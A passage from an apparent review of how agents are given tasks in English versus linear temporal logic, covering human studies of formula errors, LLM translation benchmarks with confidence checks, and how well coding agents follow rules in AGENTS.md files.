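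In practice, formula agents are less likely to have this problem because of how researchers train them. Vaezipoor and colleagues drew a new task and a new arrangement of letters for every episode, so an agent could not infer the task from the arrangement. An agent that ignored the formula would have failed most of the time. A grammar and automatic rewards make such training easy, but a program can also write out the tasks in English, as Jiang and colleagues' program did.

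The advantage shrinks when training depends on demonstrations. Whatever notation is used to label the tasks, someone has to show the robot several different ones in the same kitchen to break the link between scene and task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' results suggest choosing tasks that involve only objects that are present, but without letting the scene determine which object the robot should use.

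A formula could also be used to monitor the robot, even if the policy didn't use it. With a working labelling function, a program could detect that the robot had picked up the soup when the task was to fetch the sauce, and stop the robot.

A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train two copies of a robot model on the same demonstrations, one with English instructions and one with formulas, and then give both copies blank and changed tasks. They could then retrain both copies with several tasks per scene and test them again. If the explanation based on training data is right, both copies should ignore their tasks in the first round and follow them in the second. If the encoder is the main cause, the copy with formulas should do better in both rounds, as long as its encoder is designed for formulas.

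## Studies of people who write and read task descriptions

A formula has one exact meaning, which helps only if the writer intended it. When the writer makes a mistake, a reinforcement learner practises the wrong task and the program that checks success counts the result as a success. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) became interested in such mistakes after two of them heard a roboticist make an error while introducing LTL at a research colloquium. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed the error, although the audience knew some LTL.

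### Writing and reading LTL

Their study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students at an American university wrote translation questions for one another, and the research team kept the ones that produced the most revealing wrong answers. A year later the team put these questions to 57 students, and then to 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. Most of these 29 worked in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to specify and verify systems. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud.

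Participants wrote formulas for English descriptions, described formulas in English, and judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. The tasks involved simple systems, either a panel with a red, a green and a blue light or, in the last round, a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) added five surveys, three of them partly about LTL on finite sequences. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in both projects.

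| Group | People | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when reading formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, round 2 | 57 | 47 | 23 |
| Researchers, round 3 | 29 | 28 | 15 |
| Logic students thinking aloud, round 4 | 11 | 47 | 24 |
| Students on a course about autonomous agents, 2023 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| The same course, 2024 | 18 | 25 | 16 |
| Attendees of a symposium on temporal logic | 24 | 34 | 20 |
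| Embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 66 | 48 |
| The same course after the lecture | 24 | 63 | 39 |

The surveys had different mixes of questions, so the groups are hard to compare. But in every group, people made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and users of a formal task interface have to write them. Even the symposium's attendees got a third of their formulas wrong, though they may have been rushing to finish during the conference.

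The reading scores may overstate how well participants understood the formulas, because a participant can turn red U green into "red is on until green is on" without knowing what the formula requires. The writing scores include some mistakes caused by ambiguous English. In round 2, 18 of the 285 formulas were correct for a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" may mean that blue is on now or later, or that it is off now and comes on later. These 18 formulas account for about six of the 47 percentage points. Participants also worked without software that could have shown them what their formulas allowed.

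### Mistakes with "always", "until" and "eventually"

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always" (G). One question asked for a formula under which the red light, each time it is on, goes off one step later and comes back on one step after that. The answer is

G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)).

Without the G, the formula constrains only what follows the first state. If the red light is off at the start, the formula is true whatever happens afterwards. Likewise, a robot given alarm → stop instead of G(alarm → stop) would have to stop only if the alarm was ringing at the first step. This mistake appeared in 47 formulas in round 2, and the researchers in round 3 made it seven times.

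Participants had the most trouble reading "until". Many forgot that its second part has to happen, and thought that red U green lets red stay on forever. Half of the students in round 2 and nine of the 11 in round 4 made this mistake.

Others believed that red has to go off when green comes on. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, explain this with two sentences about robots. If a robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination, an English speaker expects the motor to stop there. If a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, nobody expects it to leave as soon as the battery is full. LTL uses the same "until" for both sentences, and it allows the motor to keep running after the robot arrives.

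Experts had particular difficulty with "the red light is on in exactly one state". Several participants wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), meaning that at some point red is on and never comes on again. But this is also true if red comes on five times, because "eventually" can refer to the fifth. A correct version also keeps red off beforehand:

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

Twelve students in round 2 and two formal-methods researchers in round 3 made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. In the later surveys, 14 people made the mistake. An agent trained on the shorter formula could visit a place any number of times, as long as it eventually stopped, and still collect the full reward.

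### Judging whether a specification is good enough

Someone given a finished specification has to decide whether it rules out everything that could go wrong. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people on this, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a grid-based game of capture-the-flag, together with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to take a flag home and avoid the red players, who never moved. Participants chose from three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it.

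They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing evenly among the three options would give 33%. Since half of the specifications were valid, a person who approved every one would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to err by approving invalid specifications. They judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, most of their answers were wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This error is worse for safety than rejecting a valid specification, because the reviewer approves a specification that needed correcting.

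People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher. However, the 13 people in that group were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text, and as tree diagrams. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar symbols are the main obstacle. Wording could still matter, since the English was a literal translation of the symbols and a well-written paragraph might have worked better.

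The question is difficult partly because it covers every behaviour that a specification permits. Suppose the specification is F flag ∧ G ¬caught, or in English, "reach the flag at some point, and never get caught". A plan to take the flag home satisfies it, but so does a plan to take the flag and then stand still, which doesn't win. To reject the specification, a reader has to think of the second plan, and the English sentence makes that no easier than the formula does.

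A program can do this search the same way it compares any two formulas, if someone has also written the condition for winning as a formula. So a formula's precision may be more useful to checking software than to a human reviewer. Many researchers have assumed otherwise. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, but none had tested this on people other than the authors.

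### How people phrase instructions in ordinary language

People who give instructions in English don't have to learn any operators, but they leave a lot unspecified. In *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) asked 58 people online how they would tell a phone assistant to do something that depended on a condition, such as playing different music at different times of day. Forty-one were not programmers. The researchers described the tasks mostly in pictures to avoid influencing how people worded their answers.

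A third of the participants who saw only the pictures used vague conditions such as "if it is daytime", even though they had just read example instructions with clearly defined conditions. Among participants who also saw a screenshot of a relevant app, only 9% did so, and the rest wrote things like "before 7 pm". The difference was statistically significant. Apparently many people can be precise when they are shown a suitable quantity.

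Participants also sometimes left out what should happen when the condition was false. In 18% of 39 descriptions, the assistant needed this alternative but it was missing. In another 33%, it was missing but a human listener could have worked it out. For example, someone who asks for an Uber if the nearest public transport is more than half a mile away presumably wants to take public transport otherwise.

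These omissions resemble the missing "always" in LTL. However, a listener can guess what a sentence leaves out or ask about it, while an agent given an incomplete formula may do anything the remaining clauses permit.

Li and colleagues built PUMICE, an assistant that asks users to explain the parts of an instruction it can't interpret. If a user says "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino", PUMICE recognises a condition and an action but has no definition of either. It asks how to tell whether it is hot, and the user might answer that the temperature is above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. It then asks where to find the temperature, and the user opens a weather app and points to the number. After the user has shown it how to order the drink, it asks what to do if it isn't hot. In temporal logic terms, the conversation makes "hot" an atomic proposition and gives it a labelling function, which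 reads the number from the app.

Ten people tried PUMICE in a laboratory, and all completed all four tasks. But the researchers had asked them to keep trying until the automation worked, so this result doesn't show how often the dialogue succeeded the first time. The study had no control group, and a tutorial had advised participants to explain their concepts in terms of things they could find in apps. The six people with little or no programming experience took about 23 minutes, one minute longer than the programmers. One participant said that teaching the assistant would take too long unless a task was very repetitive, since he could do it himself "with 5 taps".

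The study shows that dialogue can make a vague condition precise, at least for simple comparisons with a number on a screen. PUMICE couldn't combine conditions, as in "cold and raining", and its tasks didn't involve the sequences and prohibitions that make temporal logic hard. Current language models can interpret far more varied sentences than PUMICE's parser could, but the word "hot" still doesn't specify what temperature a particular user considers hot.

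The 33% of people who were vague in English can't be compared directly with the 47% of formulas that were wrong. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of answers, the tasks were unrelated, and a vague sentence may still lead to the right behaviour. None of these researchers had the same people give an agent the same tasks in both forms.

### Training, patterns and structured English

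Some people learn to write LTL well. In 2023, students on the autonomous-agents course who had heard a lecture on LTL answered 92% of the questions from the 2022 study correctly. They were final-year or master's students who had chosen to study temporal logic for agents, so few users of a household robot would resemble them. A lecture made much less difference for the embedded-systems students, whose share of wrong formulas fell from 66% to 63%, although the second set of questions was harder.

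Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, turned the list of known mistakes into an online tutor. The tutor creates the wrong options for a multiple-choice question by introducing one mistake at a time into a correct formula. If the correct formula is G(engine → F headlight), leaving out the "always" (G) gives engine → F headlight, and leaving out the "eventually" (F) gives G(engine → headlight). If a learner picks a wrong option, the tutor shows a sequence of events on which the two formulas disagree. After at least five wrong answers, it also explains the misconception the learner most probably has.

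By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing "always" was again the most common problem, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers. Prasad and colleagues did not compare the tutor's users with other learners, so it is unclear how much the tutor helps.

The tutor trains people to write formulas and to check single sequences, which may not prepare them for the task in the capture-the-flag experiment. Siu and colleagues propose training reviewers to look for cases that break the rules, as auditors do. They also suggest asking reviewers which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one they are shown. They did not test either idea.

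Specification patterns spare people most of the writing. Dwyer and colleagues collected common types of requirements from industrial and academic examples, and Menghi and colleagues did the same for robot missions, drawing on hundreds of natural-language requirements. The user picks a pattern, such as visiting several places in order, and fills in the places. An expert has already written the formula, so the user can't forget the "always" or misplace the "until". But users still have to know what they want. "Visit the kitchen, then the office" may or may not allow the robot to return to the kitchen on the way, and a user who hasn't thought about this can easily pick the wrong pattern.

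The tutor also uses patterns to produce readable English. For example, it renders G(a → F b) as "whenever a holds, eventually b will hold". It translates formulas that match no pattern piece by piece, so F(n → G z) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Its designers admit that such sentences are confusing.

English keywords in a formal language can cause errors. In round 2 of the 2022 study, students used a notation that uses "after" for "next". Some wrote "red after not red", as if "after" joined two clauses the way it does in English. The software inserted an "and" wherever it found a space between two terms, so it accepted this as a valid formula with a different meaning. The language's maintainers have since agreed to change that rule, and the course replaced "after" with "next_state".

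### Judging examples in place of formulas

People are better at judging a single sequence of events than at writing or describing formulas. In the surveys by Greenman and colleagues, the agent students misjudged only 2% to 3% of sequences and the symposium's attendees 8%. Even the embedded-systems students got no more than 27% wrong. Several researchers have therefore tried to find out what a person means by showing that person examples.

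Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built PICK, a tool that helps users check which formula fits a description. It starts from several candidate formulas, which may come from a language model. PICK finds sequences that some candidates accept and others reject, and shows them one at a time to the user, who says whether each fits the description. It drops any candidate that conflicts with two of the user's answers.

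The researchers tested PICK on 50 people recruited online, who didn't need to know LTL. For each of three descriptions, the candidates were formulas that participants in the earlier surveys had written, including a correct one. The PICK users ended up with the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases, or 56%. In the two earlier projects, people who knew LTL had written correct formulas for the same descriptions 43% and 44% of the time. The PICK users typically classified 13 sequences when there were nine candidates and eight when there were three.

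This comparison favours PICK, because its users could rely on a correct formula being among the candidates, while the earlier participants had to write one themselves. The difference was statistically significant for only one of the three descriptions, the one about a red light that is on exactly once. "Eventually" had also misled the experts on that description, so it makes sense that concrete sequences helped most there.

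Prasad and colleagues ran better-controlled tests with two other formal languages. A comparison group chose directly from the list of candidates, while PICK users judged examples. One version of PICK showed the candidates during judging, and the other hid them. For one set of access rules for financial documents, 40% of the comparison group picked the correct version, against 66% to 70% of PICK users. For one text-search pattern, the figures were 22% against 60% to 72%. The comparison group did worse on all seven problems and significantly worse on five, though on two of those five the difference was significant for only one version of PICK. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other on any problem.

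PICK can find the right formula only if it is among the candidates. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, avoid this limit by having a program list every formula up to a certain size, which can mean millions of them. One of their examples is a robot that must deliver each object before it picks up the next:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

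The learner found this formula after 16 labelled sequences and one plain-language hint that a delivery should follow a pickup. Without the hint, it needed 20 sequences. It identified all 36 formulas when it compared all the remaining candidates, and needed on average fewer than seven labels beyond the first ten.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that always labelled sequences correctly. The learner discards every formula that disagrees with any label, so one wrong label from a human teacher would permanently eliminate the right formula. The PICK researchers had this problem in their pilot tests on text-search patterns. When one contrary vote was enough to remove a candidate, many participants eliminated all of them, so the tool now requires two.

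## Studies of translating instructions into formulas

Many researchers want to combine the two interfaces. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, a model translates it into a formula, and the agent follows the formula. Even people who know LTL get many formulas wrong, so a reliable translator would remove one of the main drawbacks of the formal interface.

### Where errors enter

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, give a robot the instruction "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there". The correct formula is

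F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument),

which means that at some point the robot is at the monument, takes a photo and never leaves again. A typical system finds the phrases that refer to facts, maps them to propositions and writes the formula. Someone or something then checks the formula, and the agent executes it.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the phrases | "go to monument 3", "take a picture", "stay there" | the system overlooks "stay there" |
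| Map them to propositions | monument, photo, monument | "there" becomes some other place |
| Write the formula | F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument) | F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument |
| Check the formula | a wrong formula goes no further | a wrong formula passes |
| Execute it | the robot photographs the monument and stays | the labelling function mistakes another statue for monument 3 |

GPT-4o actually wrote the wrong formula in the third row. The misplaced bracket puts "always" (G) outside "eventually" (F), so the robot has to be at the monument from the first step. The formula isn't contradictory, because a robot that starts there can satisfy it, so a program that looks only for contradictions would miss the error.

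### From grammars to GPT-3

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) gives a short history of these translators. Early ones relied on hand-written grammars and sentence templates. Researchers then trained neural networks on pairs of sentences and formulas. The networks were less rigid than the grammars, but rephrasing a sentence could still cause errors. With large language models, a few examples in the prompt could replace this training.

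In 2022, Tuli and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could translate recipes from their cooking games into formulas. They gave it six recipes with their formulas and asked it to translate another. The most powerful version translated 93.2% of 234 cases exactly, and another 5.6% correctly except for brackets and spaces. A smaller, faster version got every case wrong. For a recipe with a banana, a hot pepper and a potato, it invented the propositions zucchini_fry_player and banana_is_frozen.

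By the standards of temporal logic, this was an easy test. The *Supplementary Material to Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022) gives the full prompt, in which all six recipes follow one template. All six formulas are lists of "eventually" conditions joined by "and", and none fixes an order or forbids anything. The propositions also follow directly from the wording, so "dice the cilantro" becomes cilantro_is_diced. The larger model handled ingredients and cooking methods missing from the examples, but nothing in the examples required it to choose where to put an "always" or whether to use an "until".

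### Scores with and without the propositions

In later benchmarks, results depend heavily on whether someone has already done the first two steps. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents three sets of instructions, for a warehouse robot, a search-and-rescue robot and a traffic-light system. In one test, placeholders replaced every referring phrase, so the translator received sentences like "prop_1 must keep holding until prop_2 holds". The best system, a small network trained for this job, got 100% of the formulas right in all three settings.

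Connecting the phrases to the world was much harder. In the warehouse, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" must be translated to deliver(bench, loading_dock), and "glass for alcoholic beverage" means a wine glass. The best language model correctly mapped all of a sentence's phrases 69% of the time in search and rescue, 51% in the traffic setting and only 13% in the warehouse. Few people would call a bench a long chair, so some of the difficulty comes from how the researchers generated the phrases. The models were also small and dated from 2025 or earlier.

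For the whole pipeline, English and colleagues report scores of 46% to 60% for the best system. These figures are probably too high. The warehouse score is 46%, but only 13% of sentences had fully correct propositions, so the scoring cannot have required every proposition to be right. The figures also nearly match those from a separate test that a wrong formula can pass, because the formula only has to accept one good sequence of events and reject one bad one.

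Even with placeholders, the near-perfect scores depended on simple formulas. English and colleagues used only 43 formula patterns. Bayat and colleagues had a program generate 1,475 formulas at random, some with ten propositions and up to nine levels of nested temporal operators. The program turned each formula into literal English, and three language models paraphrased the result. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% of the sentences correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 67%. Accuracy fell as the formula's syntax tree, nesting or automaton grew. Sentence length made little difference once the researchers held these constant. When they replaced the placeholders with coloured regions that a robot could visit, Opus 4.7's accuracy fell to 48%.

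Not all of the remaining errors are the translator's fault. The researchers inspected the paraphrases that every model had got wrong, and ended up rewriting 29% of all the paraphrases in the benchmark, which raised average scores by 9 to 11 points. A sample translation in their own prompt is also debatable. It renders "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as

prop_1 → G prop_2,

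which applies only if prop_1 holds at the very first step. Many readers would expect G(prop_1 → G prop_2), a rule that applies whenever prop_1 holds. The missing "always" is the same one that people leave out most often when they write LTL, but here a model that included it would be marked wrong.

Scores fall further in specialised domains. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) used more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace, medical devices and home automation. Their translator received a definition of every proposition, such as "lane departure detected", but had to work out which ones the sentence referred to. It got 28% of the formulas right, and 19% without the definitions. The best general language model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, got 15% right.

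Results for Lang2LTL, an older translator, show that a success rate in one setting can be a poor guide to the rate in another. On Sundarsingh and colleagues' delivery tasks, Lang2LTL succeeded 83% of the time when its prompt included examples of such tasks, and 54% with its original examples. On Quansah and Bonnah's requirements, it succeeded 2% of the time. The formulas for those requirements were also more deeply nested, so the unfamiliar subject matter explains only part of the drop.

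| Test | What the translator has to do | Best score without human help |
|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues, placeholders | write the formula, from 43 patterns | 100% |
| English and colleagues, full sentences | find the propositions and write the formula | 46% to 60%, probably overstated |
| Bayat and colleagues, placeholders | write the formula, often a complex one | 69% |
| Bayat and colleagues, coloured regions | find the propositions and write the formula | 48% |
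| Quansah and Bonnah, thirteen fields | choose among defined propositions and write the formula | 28% |

### Checking a formula before using it

The easiest safeguard is a program that rejects formulas that have bad syntax, that nothing can satisfy, or that are true whatever happens. In Quansah and Bonnah's tests, this caught 28% of the wrong translations. The other 72% were sensible formulas for some other task. The researchers examined 100 of these and found that 41 had an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, as in the monument example. Another 28 had mix-ups between related operators, such as "until" and a weaker version that doesn't require the second event to happen.

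Another check is to translate the formula back into English. Bayat and colleagues' system does this with fixed rules and asks the user to confirm the result before it builds a controller. The faulty monument formula would be translated as something like "eventually monument and photo hold, and always monument holds". An attentive user might notice the problem, but Bayat and colleagues did not measure how often users do. In the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, people tended to approve faulty specifications even when reading them in English.

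Yalcinkaya and colleagues checked the sentences they generated from automata by comparing automata, which a program can do exactly. This worked because they started with an automaton whose meaning was already settled. A user's sentence comes with no such automaton. Translating the sentence into a formula, back into English, and then into a second formula would not catch every error. If the system misread the original sentence but made no further mistakes, the two formulas would match. Only a comparison with the original sentence could reveal the error, and that again requires someone or something to interpret English.

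Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, used language models to check whether formulas matched the user's instructions. One model translated the formula back into natural language, and another rated how well the result agreed with the original instruction. They also had the translator translate each instruction five times and used a program to count how many of the formulas were equivalent. They scored each method by how often it rated a random wrong translation as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

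| Check | Signal temporal logic | Spatial logic for robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| Translating back | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Repeated translation | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Both combined | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The columns also differ in the translator. GPT-5.2, given twenty examples, translated into signal temporal logic, while a smaller model trained on the task translated into the spatial logic. The checks helped in both cases, but for GPT-5.2 they were only moderately better than guessing. Agreement between attempts was an especially poor guarantee of correctness, as 37.5% of GPT-5.2's consistent answers were wrong.

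A user who can't read formulas can still answer a question about behaviour. For the two monument formulas, a program could ask whether the robot may start at the gate, walk to the monument, take its photo and stay. If the user says yes, the program can reject the faulty formula. PICK, the tool by Prasad and colleagues, works this way. A model could supply the candidate formulas by translating the instruction several times, but if it made the same mistake each time, the right formula would not be among them.

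L*LM (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2024) is an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a language model whether particular sequences of events would fulfil the task, instead of asking it for a whole formula. The language model answers on the basis of the written instruction, while demonstrations of the task provide separate evidence that can correct a misreading of the instruction. The learner still depends on the language model's interpretation for behaviour that no demonstration covers.

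### Asking for help or refusing

Some systems try to detect doubtful translations. Sundarsingh and colleagues have GPT-4o build the formula one operator or proposition at a time. They collect ten answers from it at each step and use the share that agree on a candidate as a measure of confidence.

The system then needs a threshold for how much agreement is enough. For each of 200 tasks with known formulas, the researchers find the lowest share f that the correct candidate received at any step from either GPT-4o or a second model, and give the task a score r = 1 − f. For a target success rate of 1 − α, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and set the threshold q to the score in position ⌈201(1 − α)⌉, which is 191 for a target of 95%. On a new task, the system keeps every candidate with a share of at least 1 − q. This procedure, called conformal prediction, ensures that the correct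 candidate survives every step with at least the target probability, as long as the new tasks come from the same source as the 200.

If only one candidate remains, the system uses it. If several remain, it queries the second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps the candidates that both models support. If more than one is still left, the user chooses. The table shows the results for delivery tasks like those used to set the threshold, and for unfamiliar tasks such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring.

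| Target | Familiar: success | Familiar: user helped | Unfamiliar: success | Unfamiliar: user helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the method reached its target success rate and rarely asked the user for help. Without the second model, it needed help with 30% to 37% of the formulas. On unfamiliar tasks, its success rate fell well short of the target, but it asked for help only slightly more often because it was confident in its wrong answers.

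The guarantee also assumes that the user always chooses correctly. The user sees a partly built formula and several possible next pieces, which may be operators. Someone who needs a translator because they can't write LTL may not be able to choose between them.

Wang and colleagues' system refuses to translate when its combined check looks too suspicious. To set the limit, they take n instructions with known formulas and let R(τ) be the share of all n that the system would accept and get wrong if it accepted every suspicion score up to τ. They choose the largest τ for which

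n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

On average, the system then accepts wrong translations for at most a share α of all instructions, again provided that new instructions resemble the old ones. Because the total includes instructions the system refused, the error rate among accepted translations can be higher than α. With α set to 10%, the system accepted about 35% of the instructions for signal temporal logic, so as many as 10/35, or 29%, of the accepted translations could be wrong. That is better than the translator's original error rate of 42% to 55%, but a user told "10% risk" would probably expect far fewer errors. For the spatial logic, the system accepted 89% of instructions, so at most about 11% of the accepted translations would be wrong.

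GPT-5.2 got more than half of the LTL formulas wrong, and no threshold could meet the 10% limit, so the system refused every instruction. Refusing is right when the translator is this unreliable, but it leaves the user without a usable interface.

### Acting on the sentence directly

An agent can also plan directly from the sentence, without a formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested CMAS, a planner that does this by asking a language model for a sequence of actions. It succeeded on 88% of 182 tasks. A version of their translator that never asked for help succeeded on 87.4% of the same tasks, or about one fewer.

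The researchers did not run the translated formulas through a planner for this comparison. They counted every correct translation as a successful plan because the planner they had in mind always finds a plan if one exists. CMAS was designed for teams of robots but controlled only one here, and neither system had to move a real robot. We can therefore learn little about execution from the result, but it provides no evidence that writing a formula first helps a language model understand the instruction.

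The full version of their translator reaches 99% on similar tasks, but it gets help from a second model and sometimes from the user, and CMAS had neither. Planners that use no formula can also ask for help. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one, KnowNo, which asks for clarification when the instruction and the scene leave it too uncertain about what to do. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same opportunities for help.

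Cohen and colleagues' agent beat a network that took the sentence directly, but it could test its candidate formulas against a reward that already encoded what the user meant. A household robot usually can't test formulas this way.

Execution can be very reliable once the formula is correct. For each correctly translated task that their software supported, Bayat and colleagues tried to build a controller for a simulated two-wheeled vehicle. They succeeded for 97% of these tasks, and every controller they built satisfied its formula. Only 48% of the instructions had been translated correctly, so most of the pipeline's failures were translation errors.

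### Is the ambiguity only moved?

A sceptic can object that translation only makes a model resolve the ambiguity of language earlier, rather than removing it. The benchmarks support this objection. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in one dataset that each appear with conflicting formulas, all listed as correct. No translator can get all of these right, and no check based only on the sentence and the formula can determine which answer will be scored as correct.

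Sundarsingh and colleagues give an example from their own data. A robot has to deliver a pass from a house to an office, and must stay out of region 5 until it reaches street 4. If D is the formula for the delivery, the instruction has at least two readings:

- delivery at any time: (¬region5 U street4) ∧ D
- delivery after reaching the street: ¬region5 U (street4 ∧ D)

A robot that makes the delivery and then goes to street 4 satisfies only the first formula. The researchers intended the first formula, so they counted the other as an error. They acknowledge that someone else might choose differently and that their guarantee holds only for their own choice. A 99% success rate therefore means 99% agreement with the reference formulas, whose writers may interpret the sentence differently from the user.

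Defenders of translation can accept all this. An agent that acts directly on the sentence also settles on a reading, but nobody can tell which one until it acts. A formula records the reading, so a person can inspect it and a program can test it before the agent acts on a mistake.

That reply holds only if the user can judge what they are shown. A formula, or a literal English version of it, is often not enough. Concrete examples work better, but only if they include a case on which the possible readings differ. In the delivery task, most examples would not help, because a robot that goes to the street first and delivers afterwards satisfies both formulas. A person or a program has to come up with the other reading before anyone can ask about it.

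The user also has to know what the propositions mean. If the robot's detector for "tidy" ignores the dishes, a user who approves F tidy may still end up with dirty dishes. They can't discover the omission by reading the formula, but they might by testing the labelling function on a few photographs of the room.

Finally, the agent has to follow the formula. Guo and colleagues point out that a readable intermediate step is easier to inspect, but that being readable doesn't show that it matches the surroundings or that the agent relies on it. A controller that a program builds from the formula, like Bayat and colleagues', follows the formula as far as its model of the vehicle is accurate, but a learned policy may not follow it. LTL2Action, for example, failed almost every formula with an unfamiliar structure in the SpecRLBench tests, so a user could have approved the right task and the agent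 could still have done something else.

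## Language models and the agents built on them

People, including programmers, tell general-purpose AI systems what to do almost entirely in prose. Programmers who use coding agents usually keep standing instructions in a text file, often called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan et al., 2026) cites a survey that found such files in 90.6% of 2,853 open-source projects. A typical entry, "always run the linter before finishing", could easily be written in temporal logic, but programmers write it in English.

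Developers can make such instructions more formal by rewriting the prompt to be more like code, or they can keep the prompt in prose and have a separate program enforce a formal version of it. The evidence for enforcement is much stronger.

### Pseudo-code and more explicit prompts

*Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known result in favour of formal prompts. Pseudo-code looks like a program but is meant for readers, and a computer can't run it. The researchers rewrote the English instructions for 132 language tasks as functions in the style of the programming language Python. The function for judging a sentence's mood, for example, returns "positive" if sentiment_is_positive(sentence) is true and "negative" otherwise. Nothing defines sentiment_is_positive, so the model still has to judge the mood, just as F tidy leaves the labelling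 function to decide whether "tidy" is true.

The table gives the classification results as weighted F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels.

| Model | English | Pseudo-code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 2 billion parameters | 0.239 | 0.354 |
| CodeGen, 6 billion parameters | 0.215 | 0.375 |
| BLOOM, 3 billion parameters | 0.214 | 0.288 |
| BLOOM, 7 billion parameters | 0.203 | 0.285 |

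Pseudo-code improved every model by 7 to 16 points. But a program that always gave the most common answer would have scored 0.362, and only the larger CodeGen model with pseudo-code beat that. On question answering, the BLOOM models did slightly better with English. The pseudo-code contained English comments and descriptions. When the researchers removed them, the larger CodeGen model's score fell from 0.375 to 0.348, so this English text explains only a small part of the model's gain.

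None of these models was trained to follow instructions, whereas current models get a lot of such training, mostly in prose. The result therefore describes an earlier kind of model, and more recent studies have found less consistent results.

Jin (2025), in *FASTRIC*, wrote four English versions of the instructions for a simple mathematics tutor, which asks a question, marks the answer, and then asks whether the child wants "MORE" or "CHANGE". The briefest version was a short description, and the most explicit had numbered steps, jumps between them and words like MUST. Jin held 20 conversations of 21 turns with each version and measured the share of turns completed before the tutor's first mistake.

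| Model | Briefest | Second | Third | Most explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

ChatGPT-5's score collapsed at the most explicit level because it rejected the child's "more" when the instructions said "MORE". This was correct by the literal text, which told the tutor to reject any command other than "MORE" or "CHANGE". The scoring also magnifies the mistake, since a tutor that rejects the first "more", at turn 7, gets 6/21, or 0.29, however well it might have handled the remaining turns. Still, a model may follow instructions written in the style of a program as literally as a computer would, which isn't always what the writer wanted.

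Newer models can read compact notations. In *PromptMN*, Dovdon (2026) marked up prompts with short directives for goals, constraints and plans. Several models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, interpreted the directives correctly without extra training. Dovdon did not compare the notation with ordinary prose, so it is unknown whether the notation made the models more reliable.

### Four wordings of one rule

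Tsuchida and colleagues tested how much the wording of a single rule matters. They added one line to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks, which required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. The line came in four wordings:

- direct: add the comment to every function you add or modify
- with a reason: the same, because an audit system uses the comment
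- conditional: if you add or modify a function, add the comment
- prohibition: never add or modify a function without the comment

A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. The table gives the compliance rates in per cent.

| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
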